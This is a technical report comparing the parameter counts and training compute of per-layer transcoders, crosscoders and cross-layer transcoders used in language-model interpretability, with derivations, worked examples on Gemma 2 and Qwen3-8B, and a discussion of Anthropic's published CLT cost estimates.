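# The cost of cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders compared with per-layer dictionaries

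## What are per-layer dictionaries, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders?

A sparse dictionary is a network trained on the internal activity of a larger neural network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can try to interpret. Each feature is active on few inputs, and a good one has a recognisable trigger, such as Polish surnames or the last word of a plural subject. Most dictionaries cover one layer of the model. Since 2024 researchers, at first mainly at the AI company Anthropic, have also trained dictionaries whose features span many layers, called crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. These tend to give shorter and less repetitive accounts of what a model does, but they use more compute and memory per feature because every feature needs weights for many layers. Anyone planning to study a large model has to decide whether the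 shorter account justifies the extra resources.

### The model underneath

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a vector of n numbers called the residual stream. The vector passes through L layers. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which uses a set of neurons to process each position separately. Each block reads the vector and adds its output back in. Because blocks only add to the vector, what an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later block cancels it.

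Single neurons make poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features must then overlap, which does limited harm as long as few features are active at once. A sparse dictionary is meant to separate these overlapping features. It has far more features than the n dimensions it is applied to, and training pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The resulting features are units of the dictionary, and how closely they match units of the model is still an open question. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary's width is a property of the fitted dictionary, not a count of the features the network represents.

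### Dictionaries for a single layer

Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream where it enters the MLP block of layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ for that block's output. Both are vectors of length n. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) with m features predicts the second from the first:

$$a^\ell = \sigma(E^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = D^\ell a^\ell + c^\ell$$

The encoder $E^\ell$ is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Each row belongs to one feature and determines how strongly that feature responds. The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative responses to zero, so most entries of the activation vector $a^\ell$ are zero. The decoder $D^\ell$ has one column of n numbers per feature, and the prediction is the sum of the active features' columns, each scaled by its activation. The terms $b^\ell$ and $c^\ell$ are constant offsets. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable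 LLM Feature Circuits*, train the transcoder to minimise the squared error $\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. A full set has one PLT per layer, so it has F = Lm features in total.

The older sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same equations but reconstructs the activity it was given, with $\hat{x}^\ell$ in place of $\hat{y}^\ell$. An SAE therefore describes what is present at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of computation. This difference matters for tracing circuits, the chains of features by which a model gets from prompt to answer. Two SAE features on either side of an MLP block are separated by thousands of neurons with their own thresholds, and the strength of the connection changes with every input. With a transcoder in place of the block, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's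 activation times the inner product of its decoder column with the later feature's encoder row. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that this inner product is fixed once training ends, so it can be studied without reference to any particular text. However, it describes the transcoder, and applies to the model only as far as the imitation is good.

### Why a feature might span layers

Suppose a model computes in layer 3 that a passage is about Denmark and uses that information in layer 20. The residual stream carries the information forward, so the layers in between don't have to do anything. Seventeen separate dictionaries will still each learn a Denmark feature, and nothing will identify these as the same feature.

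*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic note that introduced crosscoders, uses a hypothetical example to show how per-layer dictionaries duplicate features. Two features are present by some layer. The MLP blocks two and three layers later combine them into a third feature, and all three are still present one layer after that. Over the five layers, the first two features appear five times each and the third appears three times, so a set of per-layer SAEs lists 13 features. Most of the arrows in the resulting causal diagram only show that a feature caused itself to be present in the next layer. An ideal cross-layer dictionary would list three features, with the first two pointing to the third.

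The same note gives a second reason, cross-layer superposition. A deep model often has more layers than a given computation has steps. Two neighbouring layers can then act almost like parallel branches, each doing part of one step, so a single-layer dictionary captures only a fragment of the feature they jointly compute. This is a stronger case for cross-layer dictionaries in principle, because cleaning up duplicates afterwards would not recover a feature that each dictionary captured only in part.

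### Crosscoders

A crosscoder handles several layers with one shared list of features. In the basic version, which Lindsey and colleagues call acausal, all F features read from every layer and write to every layer:

$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E^\ell x^\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = D^\ell a + c^\ell \quad \text{for every } \ell$$

A crosscoder has a single activation vector $a$ of length F for each token, and each feature has L encoder rows and L decoder columns, one of each per layer. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all layers. Its sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder columns, so the penalty for writing to ten layers is roughly ten times the penalty for writing to one. Lindsey and colleagues chose this form partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of a set of per-layer SAEs.

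The separate columns let a feature point in a different direction at each layer, and it counts as one feature because it is active on the same inputs throughout. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most crosscoder features peak at some layer and fade on either side, many of them gradually enough to have substantial weight across most of the model, while their directions drift considerably. This pattern would be expected if layers build features jointly, but also if one layer produced a feature and the next merely amplified it, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Nicolaou and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, later measured which layers drive each feature of a standard crosscoder and found only one or two on average, even though the decoder weights were spread evenly over the layers. They attribute this to the way standard crosscoders are set up and trained, so the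 finding doesn't show that models lack jointly built features. It does mean that a broad spread of decoder weights is weak evidence for them, which leaves persistence as the better established of the two reasons.

An acausal crosscoder is awkward for tracing circuits, because a feature that reads from the last layer can help reconstruct the first. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this problem by having each feature read from only one layer and write to that layer and all later ones.

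### Cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) keeps the home layers and takes over the transcoder's target. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the form that most later work follows. With the constant offsets restored, it is

$$a^\ell = \sigma(E^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D^{k \to \ell}\, a^k + c^\ell$$

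The encoder is the same as a PLT's, with m features per layer and F = Lm in all. The decoder replaces the single matrix $D^\ell$ with a matrix $D^{k \to \ell}$ for each pair of a home layer $k$ and a target layer $\ell$ at or after it. These additional matrices are why a cross-layer transcoder needs more memory and compute than a PLT. The prediction for layer $\ell$ uses the features of layers 1 through $\ell$, so the prediction for layer 18 uses the features of all 18 layers. Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty on each feature. The penalty grows with the product of the feature's activation and the combined length of all its decoder columns, and levels off when that product is large.

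The literature uses these terms somewhat loosely. Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of crosscoders, and describe the CLT as a "strictly causal" crosscoder because its features predict only activations downstream of where they read. A weakly causal crosscoder must also reconstruct the activations it reads. In this report, "crosscoder" means the kind that reconstructs the activations it reads, and does not include CLTs.

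### Circuit tracing and attribution graphs

The main use of CLTs so far is circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues take a fixed prompt and replace every MLP block's output with the CLT's prediction of it. They then add back whatever the prediction missed, as an error term for each layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The patched model matches the original output exactly by construction, so the match doesn't measure the CLT's quality. These changes make the interactions between features linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph records those sums. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens, and each edge's weight is the amount one node contributes to another. When the source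 is a CLT feature, the edge adds up everything the feature writes between its home layer and the target. Raw graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a path backward stops at them. Freezing attention also limits the graph, which shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

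One of the paper's examples, the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", shows how the cross-layer decoder changes such a graph. With PLTs, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a CLT, they all collapse into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and leaves fewer places where a missing feature could break the chain. But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other through the layers, and the CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works that way, the CLT graph misrepresents it.

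### How researchers score a dictionary

Reconstruction error measures how far a dictionary's output is from its target, and authors usually normalise it. For example, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) divides the average squared error by the average squared size of the true activity, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting zero everywhere. Other papers divide by the variance, and may instead report "explained variance", which is one minus this ratio. For a dictionary that spans layers, the figure is normally an average over those layers.

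L0 is the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means sparser activations, which are easier to interpret up to a point. An L0 figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per layer or summed across layers. For example, 18 PLTs with 10 active features each have an L0 of 10 per layer and 180 for the whole model. Only the whole-model count makes sense for an acausal crosscoder, because its features don't belong to any single layer. Allowing more active features nearly always reduces reconstruction error, so a comparison that reports only error or only L0 can be made to favour either side.

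Two further scores apply to attribution graphs. Both use the absolute values of the edges, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt through features alone, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is more forgiving. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

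Completeness and the replacement score can differ widely. In a simple chain where every node gets a tenth of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.9 raised to the number of steps, or about 0.73 for three steps and 0.48 for seven. A dictionary that shortens chains will therefore raise its replacement score even if its predictions are no more accurate. Shi and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for why the score responds so strongly to the switch from PLTs to CLTs. Some authors report average path length as a separate measure because they consider short explanations easier to follow.

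Other tests don't use the graph. Researchers can run the model with dictionaries in place of its MLP blocks and without any error terms, then count how often its top guess for the next token matches the original's, or measure how much worse its predictions become. This is a harsh test because mistakes in early layers compound. To check whether a graph describes the model's real mechanism, researchers suppress or amplify a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Interpretability scores come from a second language model, which might, for instance, predict where a feature will be active from a short description of it. These scores are somewhat suspect, since Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dictionary with directions frozen at random scored 0.87 on such a test, compared with 0.90 for a properly trained one.

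## Why does the cost grow with the square of the number of layers?

Almost all of a dictionary's weights are in its encoder and decoder matrices. A feature in a per-layer transcoder has one encoder row and one decoder column, each with n numbers, so it has 2n weights. A feature in a cross-layer dictionary has one encoder row for every layer it reads from and one decoder column for every layer it writes to. The counts below leave out the constant offsets, which add only m + n numbers to the 2mn weights of a single-layer dictionary.

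### Cross-layer transcoders

A PLT set has L encoders and L decoders, each with mn weights:

$$N_{\text{PLT}} = 2Lmn$$

A CLT has the same L encoders but many more decoders. The features of layer 1 write to all L layers, so they need L decoder matrices. The features of layer 2 need L − 1, and so on down to the last layer, whose features write only to their own layer and need one. The total is L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2, which is also the number of ways to pair a home layer with a target layer at or after it. Adding the encoders gives

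$$N_{\text{CLT}} = Lmn + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,mn = \frac{L(L+3)}{2}\,mn$$

In a deep model the L² term dominates. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, with m written as a multiple of n. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 3 models, also attributes the quadratic growth to a decoder that is dense over every pair of layers.

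Dividing the two totals gives the size of a CLT relative to a PLT set with the same number of features:

$$\frac{N_{\text{CLT}}}{N_{\text{PLT}}} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

Ameisen and colleagues say that, for a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The exact ratio is (L + 1)/2. The ratio for the whole dictionary is roughly half that, because encoders hold half of the PLT set's parameters and the CLT has no more encoder parameters than the PLT set.

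| Layers (L) | Example model | Decoder matrices in a CLT | CLT weights ÷ PLT weights | Decoder's share of CLT weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | GPT-2 small | 78 | 3.75 | 87% |
| 26 | Gemma 2 2B | 351 | 7.25 | 93% |
| 36 | Qwen3-8B | 666 | 9.75 | 95% |
| 42 | Gemma 2 9B | 903 | 11.25 | 96% |
| 80 | Llama 3 70B | 3,240 | 20.75 | 98% |

Features in early layers have far more weights than features in late layers. In a 36-layer CLT, a feature in layer 1 has 37 vectors, while a feature in layer 36 has two, the same as in a PLT. Features in the first half of the model hold about three quarters of the decoder weights, so methods that shrink the decoder can save the most in the early layers.

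By the same ratio, a PLT set with as many parameters as a CLT can have (L + 3)/4 times as many features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues made such a comparison on GPT-2 in a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They gave their per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and their CLTs 32,768, and called the two "roughly parameter-matched". The PLT sets had 4 times as many features, while the formula gives 3.75 for 12 layers, so they had about 7 per cent more weights. At 36 layers, a PLT set with equal parameters would have nearly ten times as many features as the CLT, and it would be a stretch to treat the two dictionaries as versions of the same thing.

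### Crosscoders

Each feature of an acausal crosscoder has L encoder rows and L decoder columns, so the total for F features is

$$N_{\text{acausal}} = 2FLn$$

An acausal crosscoder's weight count has no sum over pairs of layers, so for a fixed number of features F it grows only in proportion to depth. A set of L sparse autoencoders with m features each has 2Lmn weights, the same as a PLT set. A crosscoder with F = m features has the same number of weights as the autoencoders but only 1/L as many features. If it has F = Lm features, to match their total, it has 2L²mn weights, which is L times as many. Lindsey and colleagues make both comparisons in terms of training compute and conclude that a crosscoder must do much better per feature than autoencoders to compete at equal FLOPs.

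A weakly causal crosscoder has the same number of weights as a CLT with the same features, because in both, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. For the same F, an acausal crosscoder has 4L/(L + 3) times as many weights, which approaches four in a deep model. Its features read from and write to every layer. Limiting each feature to one input layer removes nearly all the encoder weights, and preventing it from writing to earlier layers removes nearly half the decoder weights.

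In Lindsey and colleagues' example, three features are spread over five layers. Per-layer dictionaries represent them as 13 features with two vectors each, or 26 vectors in all. An ideal acausal crosscoder has only three features, but each has ten vectors, so it has more weights, with 30 vectors in all. A weakly causal crosscoder has the fewest vectors, 16. Two of its features are present in all five layers and have one row and five columns each, while the third is present in only three layers and has one row and three columns.

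A cross-layer feature can need fewer vectors than the per-layer features it replaces. If it starts at some layer and persists through the last s layers, it needs s + 1 vectors, while the s per-layer features it replaces need 2s. CLTs end up with more weights because many features matter for only a few layers but still have a vector for every later layer, and because CLTs keep m features at every layer even though sharing features was meant to reduce the number needed. An average CLT feature has (L + 3)/2 vectors and a PLT feature has two, so a CLT has the same number of weights as the PLTs if each of its features replaces (L + 3)/4 PLT features, or about ten in a 36-layer model.

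In these formulas, L is the number of layers that the dictionary covers, which may be smaller than the number in the model. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues study has no MLP block in its first layer, so their CLT covers 17 layers and has 5 times as many weights as a matching PLT set. With 18 layers, the ratio would be 5.25. The gap between layers covered and layers in the model is much larger for the crosscoders of McDougall and colleagues, which cover only four layers of each model, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of its depth. If the features are spread evenly over those four layers, each crosscoder has 1.75 times as many weights as four autoencoders with the same total number of features, whether the model has 18 layers or 62.

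### What "quadratic" assumes

The number of weights in a CLT grows roughly with the square of depth if the number of features per layer, m, and the width of the residual stream, n, stay constant. Doubling the depth from 36 to 72 layers then multiplies the weights by 3.85, close to the factor of 4 that exactly quadratic growth would give.

With the total number of features held constant, the result is different. Substituting m = F/L into the formula gives

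$$N_{\text{CLT}} = \frac{L+3}{2}\,Fn$$

which grows only linearly. The same change from 36 to 72 layers now multiplies the weights by 1.92. A PLT set with constant F has 2Fn weights at any depth. The ratio between the two dictionaries is therefore (L + 3)/4 under either assumption. Someone choosing between a CLT and a PLT set for a given model faces a multiplier that rises linearly with depth, and the square describes only how the CLT's absolute size rises from one model to another.

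Dictionary sizes are reported both per layer and as totals across all layers, so they are easy to misread. Ameisen and colleagues report totals, from 300,000 features upward. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* gives both numbers for one 12-layer CLT, 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in total. Confusing the two would misstate that dictionary's size by a factor of 12.

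In practice people also reduce m when L is large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines two openly available CLTs, one for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B with 32,768 features per layer and one for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B with 16,384. The Gemma CLT has about a fifth fewer features in total (425,984 against 524,288) but 24 per cent more vectors, because its features have an average of 14.5 vectors each, compared with 9.5 in the Llama CLT.

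How many features a deeper model needs seems to be an open empirical question. If extra layers mostly carry old features forward, a constant F would be reasonable and the growth would be close to linear. If each layer computes new features, F has to rise with L. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs of several sizes on one 36-layer model and found that unexplained variance falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$. By that rule, halving m to compensate for a doubling of depth would raise the unexplained variance by about 12 per cent. But the rule comes from a single model, so applying it across models of different depths is a guess.

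Growth can also be faster than quadratic, because deeper models are usually wider and researchers often set m as a multiple of the width. With m = en, where e is called the expansion factor, the count becomes

$$N_{\text{CLT}} = \frac{e\,n^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes CLT size as quadratic in both depth and width. Doubling both increases the number of weights nearly sixteenfold. Going from GPT-2 small (12 layers, width 768) to Llama 3 70B (80 layers, width 8,192) at a constant expansion factor multiplies the CLT's weights by about 4,200. Depth accounts for a factor of 37 and width for a factor of 114. A PLT set would grow by a factor of about 760 between the same two models, so a large part of the difficulty of studying large models would remain without cross-layer decoders.

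### Compared with the model being studied

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices whose two dimensions both scale with n, so the model grows roughly as Ln². A PLT set with a constant expansion factor grows at the same rate, so its size stays a constant multiple of the model's. A CLT grows as L²n², so its size relative to the model increases with depth.

Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70.4 billion weights, of which 56.3 billion are in the MLP blocks, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. With an expansion factor of 8, a dictionary would have 65,536 features per layer. The PLT set would have 86 billion weights, about 1.2 times as many as the model. The CLT would have 1.78 trillion, 25 times as many as the model and 32 times as many as the MLP blocks it is meant to imitate. An expansion factor of 8 is modest, since the Goodfire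 CLT for GPT-2 used 64.

### From weights to training compute

When a dictionary makes its prediction with dense arithmetic, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOPs. Training then works backward from the error, using 2 more FLOPs per weight to compute how the loss depends on each weight and another 2 to compute how it depends on each matrix's input. The total is 6 FLOPs per weight per token. The research group EleutherAI gives the same rule for training language models, where compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

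The rule is slightly too high for an encoder. Its input is recorded activity from a model that isn't being trained, so there is no need to compute how the loss depends on that input, and the cost falls to four FLOPs per weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, makes the general point that the backward pass costs as much as the forward pass in a network's first layer and twice as much in the others. Counting four for encoder weights and six for decoder weights, the dense FLOPs per token are

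$$C_{\text{PLT}} = 10\,Lmn, \qquad C_{\text{CLT}} = (3L+7)\,Lmn$$

The compute ratio is (3L + 7)/10, which is 11.5 for a 36-layer model and 24.7 for an 80-layer one. These ratios are slightly higher than those for weights because a larger share of a CLT's weights is in the decoder, where each weight takes more compute to train. The simple rule of six is accurate enough for most purposes. It overstates the compute for a PLT set by 20 per cent and for a 36-layer CLT by less than 2 per cent. The detailed count is within a few per cent of the estimates that Ameisen and colleagues published for CLTs on Gemma 2 models.

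These figures are per token, and the number of training tokens may also depend on depth. Ameisen and colleagues increased their training steps almost in proportion to the total number of features. If m and the batch size are constant, a CLT's total training compute then grows with nearly the cube of the number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues instead used the same number of tokens for every dictionary size, because the reconstruction loss had stopped improving much by then. With a constant number of tokens, total compute is quadratic in depth, like the number of weights.

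### A worked example: Qwen3-8B

Zhuo and colleagues ran their main experiments on the base version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters. It has L = 36 layers and a residual stream of width n = 4,096. Their CLT has m = 32,768 features per layer (an expansion factor of 8), for a total of F = 36 × 32,768 = 1,179,648 features.

A single encoder or decoder matrix has mn = 32,768 × 4,096 weights, or about 134 million. The 36 encoder matrices have 4.8 billion weights, and the 36 × 37/2 = 666 decoder matrices have 89.4 billion, so the CLT has 94.2 billion in total. A PLT set with the same features has 72 matrices and 9.7 billion weights. The CLT therefore has 39/4 = 9.75 times as many weights, which matches the formula.

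| Dictionary for Qwen3-8B | Total features | Encoder weights (billions) | Decoder weights (billions) | All weights (billions) | Dense training FLOPs per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLT set | 1,179,648 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 48 |
| CLT | 1,179,648 | 4.8 | 89.4 | 94.2 | 556 |
| Acausal crosscoder, F = m | 32,768 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 48 |
| Acausal crosscoder, F = Lm | 1,179,648 | 173.9 | 173.9 | 347.9 | 1,739 |

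The PLT set is slightly larger than the model it describes, and the CLT is more than eleven times as large. Dense training on the 3.2 billion tokens that Zhuo and colleagues used would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the CLT and 1.5 × 10²⁰ for the PLT set.

Training any dictionary first requires running the model to record its activity, which takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, or 16 billion FLOPs per token for Qwen3-8B. Training the PLT set takes about three times that per token, and training the CLT about 35 times. But dictionaries are trained on far fewer tokens than language models are. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, for example, would take 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 270 times the total for training the CLT once.

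The training recipe can change these numbers considerably. Zhuo and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that trains features which have stopped activating to predict the remaining error, so that they can come back into use. This runs the decoder twice per step, so their dense count uses twelve FLOPs per decoder weight instead of six. On that basis, the CLT needs about 1,090 billion FLOPs per token, nearly double the figure in the table. Almost all of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero, since only 360 of the 1.18 million features are active on any token. In *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) identify the decoder as the largest use of compute because dense arithmetic takes the same number of operations however few features are active. Skipping the zeros removes most of the decoder's FLOPs, but the dictionary still has 94 billion weights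 to store.

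## What did Anthropic report about the cost of cross-layer transcoders?

Anthropic's most detailed account of the resources needed to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is in *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a CLT can involve "significant up-front cost and effort", but argue that this can be amortised because researchers train the dictionary once and can then use it to trace many circuits. An appendix estimates the compute needed to train CLTs on two open models and describes some of the CLTs Anthropic trained for its own research.

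### Estimates for Gemma 2

The estimates cover two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or roughly 3,844 hours. Both times assume the GPU runs at 50 per cent of its peak speed. Ameisen and colleagues offer these forecasts as a rough guide for other groups.

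The formulas in the previous section come close to both figures. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of width 2,304, so the CLT would have

$$N_{\text{CLT}} = \frac{26+3}{2} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{10}$$

weights. At 6 FLOPs per weight per token, a billion tokens take 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a width of 3,584, which gives 403 billion weights and 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Both results are about 5 per cent above the published ones, and counting only 4 FLOPs for each encoder weight narrows the gap to between 3 and 4 per cent. The close match also shows that the estimates assume dense arithmetic, with no saving from skipping inactive features.

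Ameisen and colleagues don't report corresponding hours for per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The PLT figures in this table are calculated from the formulas, using the same number of features and tokens and the same GPU speed.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Residual stream width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Total features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
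| CLT weights (calculated) | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| CLT training FLOPs (published) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| CLT training FLOPs (calculated) | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| CLT H100 hours (published) | 210 | 3,844 |
| PLT H100 hours (calculated) | about 30 | about 360 |

The PLT hours use the simple rule of 6 FLOPs per weight. A more careful count gives about 26 hours for the smaller model and 300 for the larger one. Either way, the cross-layer decoder accounts for most of the total hours, roughly 180 of 210 for the smaller model and 3,500 of 3,844 for the larger one.

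The second estimate is 18 times the first, but only a small part of that increase comes from depth. The larger dictionary has 2.5 times as many features and trains on 3 times as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of 7.5. The wider residual stream contributes a factor of 1.56, and the extra layers contribute a factor of 1.55. Both dictionaries have about 33 times as many features per layer as the model has dimensions, so the number of features also rose because the model was deeper and wider.

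At an illustrative price of $3 per H100 hour, the CLTs would cost about $630 and $11,500, which are modest sums for a company but noticeable ones for a university group. Running Gemma to record its activity would add only about 1 per cent to the compute, but trial runs could add much more. In their joint report with other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs with JumpReLU, the activation function Anthropic used, need careful tuning because the learning rate and the sparsity penalty settings affect one another. Bad choices leave many features that never activate. The assumed 50 per cent efficiency may also be hard to reach, since CLTs move far more data between GPUs than PLTs do.

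### The CLTs that Anthropic trained

Anthropic's own dictionaries were larger. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features on their 18-layer research model, and with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The largest run on the research model used about 3 billion tokens of pretraining text, and the largest on Haiku used about 16 billion tokens of mixed pretraining and fine-tuning data.

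Anthropic did not publish FLOPs or GPU hours for these runs, or the width of Haiku's residual stream, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute the largest dictionary took. For the research model, they can at least calculate how compute depends on width. The CLT covers 17 layers, so a feature has ten vectors on average, and 10 million features have 100 million. Every 1,000 dimensions of width add 100 billion weights and 1.8 × 10²¹ training FLOPs, or about 1,000 H100 hours at 50 per cent efficiency.

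Any figure for Haiku is hypothetical. The largest Haiku run had 6 times as many features and 5.3 times as many tokens as the Gemma 2 9B estimate. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken 32 times the compute, about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs or 123,000 H100 hours. A thousand H100s could finish that in about five days, for roughly $370,000 at the same illustrative price. The true figure could be well above or below this, but training a dictionary of that size is clearly a much larger project than training the one for Gemma 2 2B.

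The largest run uses most of the compute in a series like this because Ameisen and colleagues lengthened training almost in proportion to the number of features. With a constant batch size, a dictionary with ten times as many features has ten times as many weights and trains on nearly ten times as many tokens, so it takes nearly a hundred times the compute. Going from 300,000 to 10 million features multiplies the compute by about a thousand. If each dictionary in a series had three times as many features as the one before, all the smaller runs together would use only about an eighth as much compute as the largest.

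Anthropic set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the training FLOPs. With a hundred times more compute, the learning rate is about a tenth as large. Anthropic describes both rules as best guesses from earlier experiments, not precise scaling laws. The rules also don't seem to carry over between models, since the largest Haiku run used about 530 tokens per feature and the largest run on the research model used about 300.

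A constant sparsity penalty worked for every dictionary size on the 18-layer model, but on Haiku the number of active features rose with dictionary size unless the researchers also raised the penalty. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, summed over layers, because in earlier trials this had seemed to produce readable graphs. Anyone scaling up a CLT on a new model would probably have to repeat some of this tuning, which is part of the "effort" they warned about.

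### Does amortisation justify the expense?

Ameisen and colleagues say that CLTs made circuits simpler and more interpretable, enough to justify the investment. Once a CLT is trained, computing an attribution graph takes about one backward pass through the model for each active feature in the prompt. A 20-token prompt with 200 active features per token needs about 4,000 passes, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs on Gemma 2 2B, so training the CLT takes as much compute as a million such graphs. Almost nobody will trace a million circuits in one model, so training will remain the larger part of the compute per graph.

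The training compute per graph can still be small when a dictionary is used for a realistic number of graphs. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, had produced more than 7,000 attribution graphs by the time of their joint report. Those graphs covered several models and dictionaries, but if they had all used a single Gemma 2 2B CLT, its training would have taken less than two minutes of H100 time per graph. For the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, it would have taken 33 minutes per graph.

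But this argument applies equally to PLTs, which researchers can also reuse and which cost less to train. A CLT's graphs must therefore have some advantage that justifies the additional training, most plausibly that they save researchers time. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even their pruned graphs take considerable time and effort to understand. For Gemma 2 2B, the additional 180 GPU hours would cost about $540, so a CLT would pay for itself if its shorter graphs saved a skilled researcher a day or so in total. In the hypothetical Haiku case, the additional cost is about $330,000, so the CLT would need to save months or years of work, or reveal something that a PLT would miss.

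Amortisation also depends on how long people study the same model, because a CLT fits only one model and a successor needs a new CLT. If many groups study an open model for years, its CLT gets plenty of use, whereas a company that replaces its models every few months has less time to recover the cost. Ameisen and colleagues say that the same procedure also gives useful insights with PLTs or even with the model's own neurons, and they expect somebody to develop better methods than CLTs.

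### Changes in Anthropic's practice since March 2025

Within four months, members of the same team were more pessimistic about how far any transcoder could scale. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary note from July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue that transcoders break computation into too many small pieces. When the task is adding numbers, for instance, a transcoder learns separate features for particular combinations of digits, such as 6 and 9, like entries in a lookup table. The researchers expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an "astronomical number of features" and many more parameters than the model has.

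Their alternative, called a MOLT, replaces features with sparsely active linear transforms:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active, as an encoder row does for a feature. The matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ then compute an output whose direction depends on the input $x$, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At equal L0, their smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as many FLOPs. The largest of those transcoders had about 10 million features for a single layer, a third as many as Anthropic's largest CLT had for the whole model. The gains from additional compute appeared to be levelling off, though the researchers say poor tuning may explain this.

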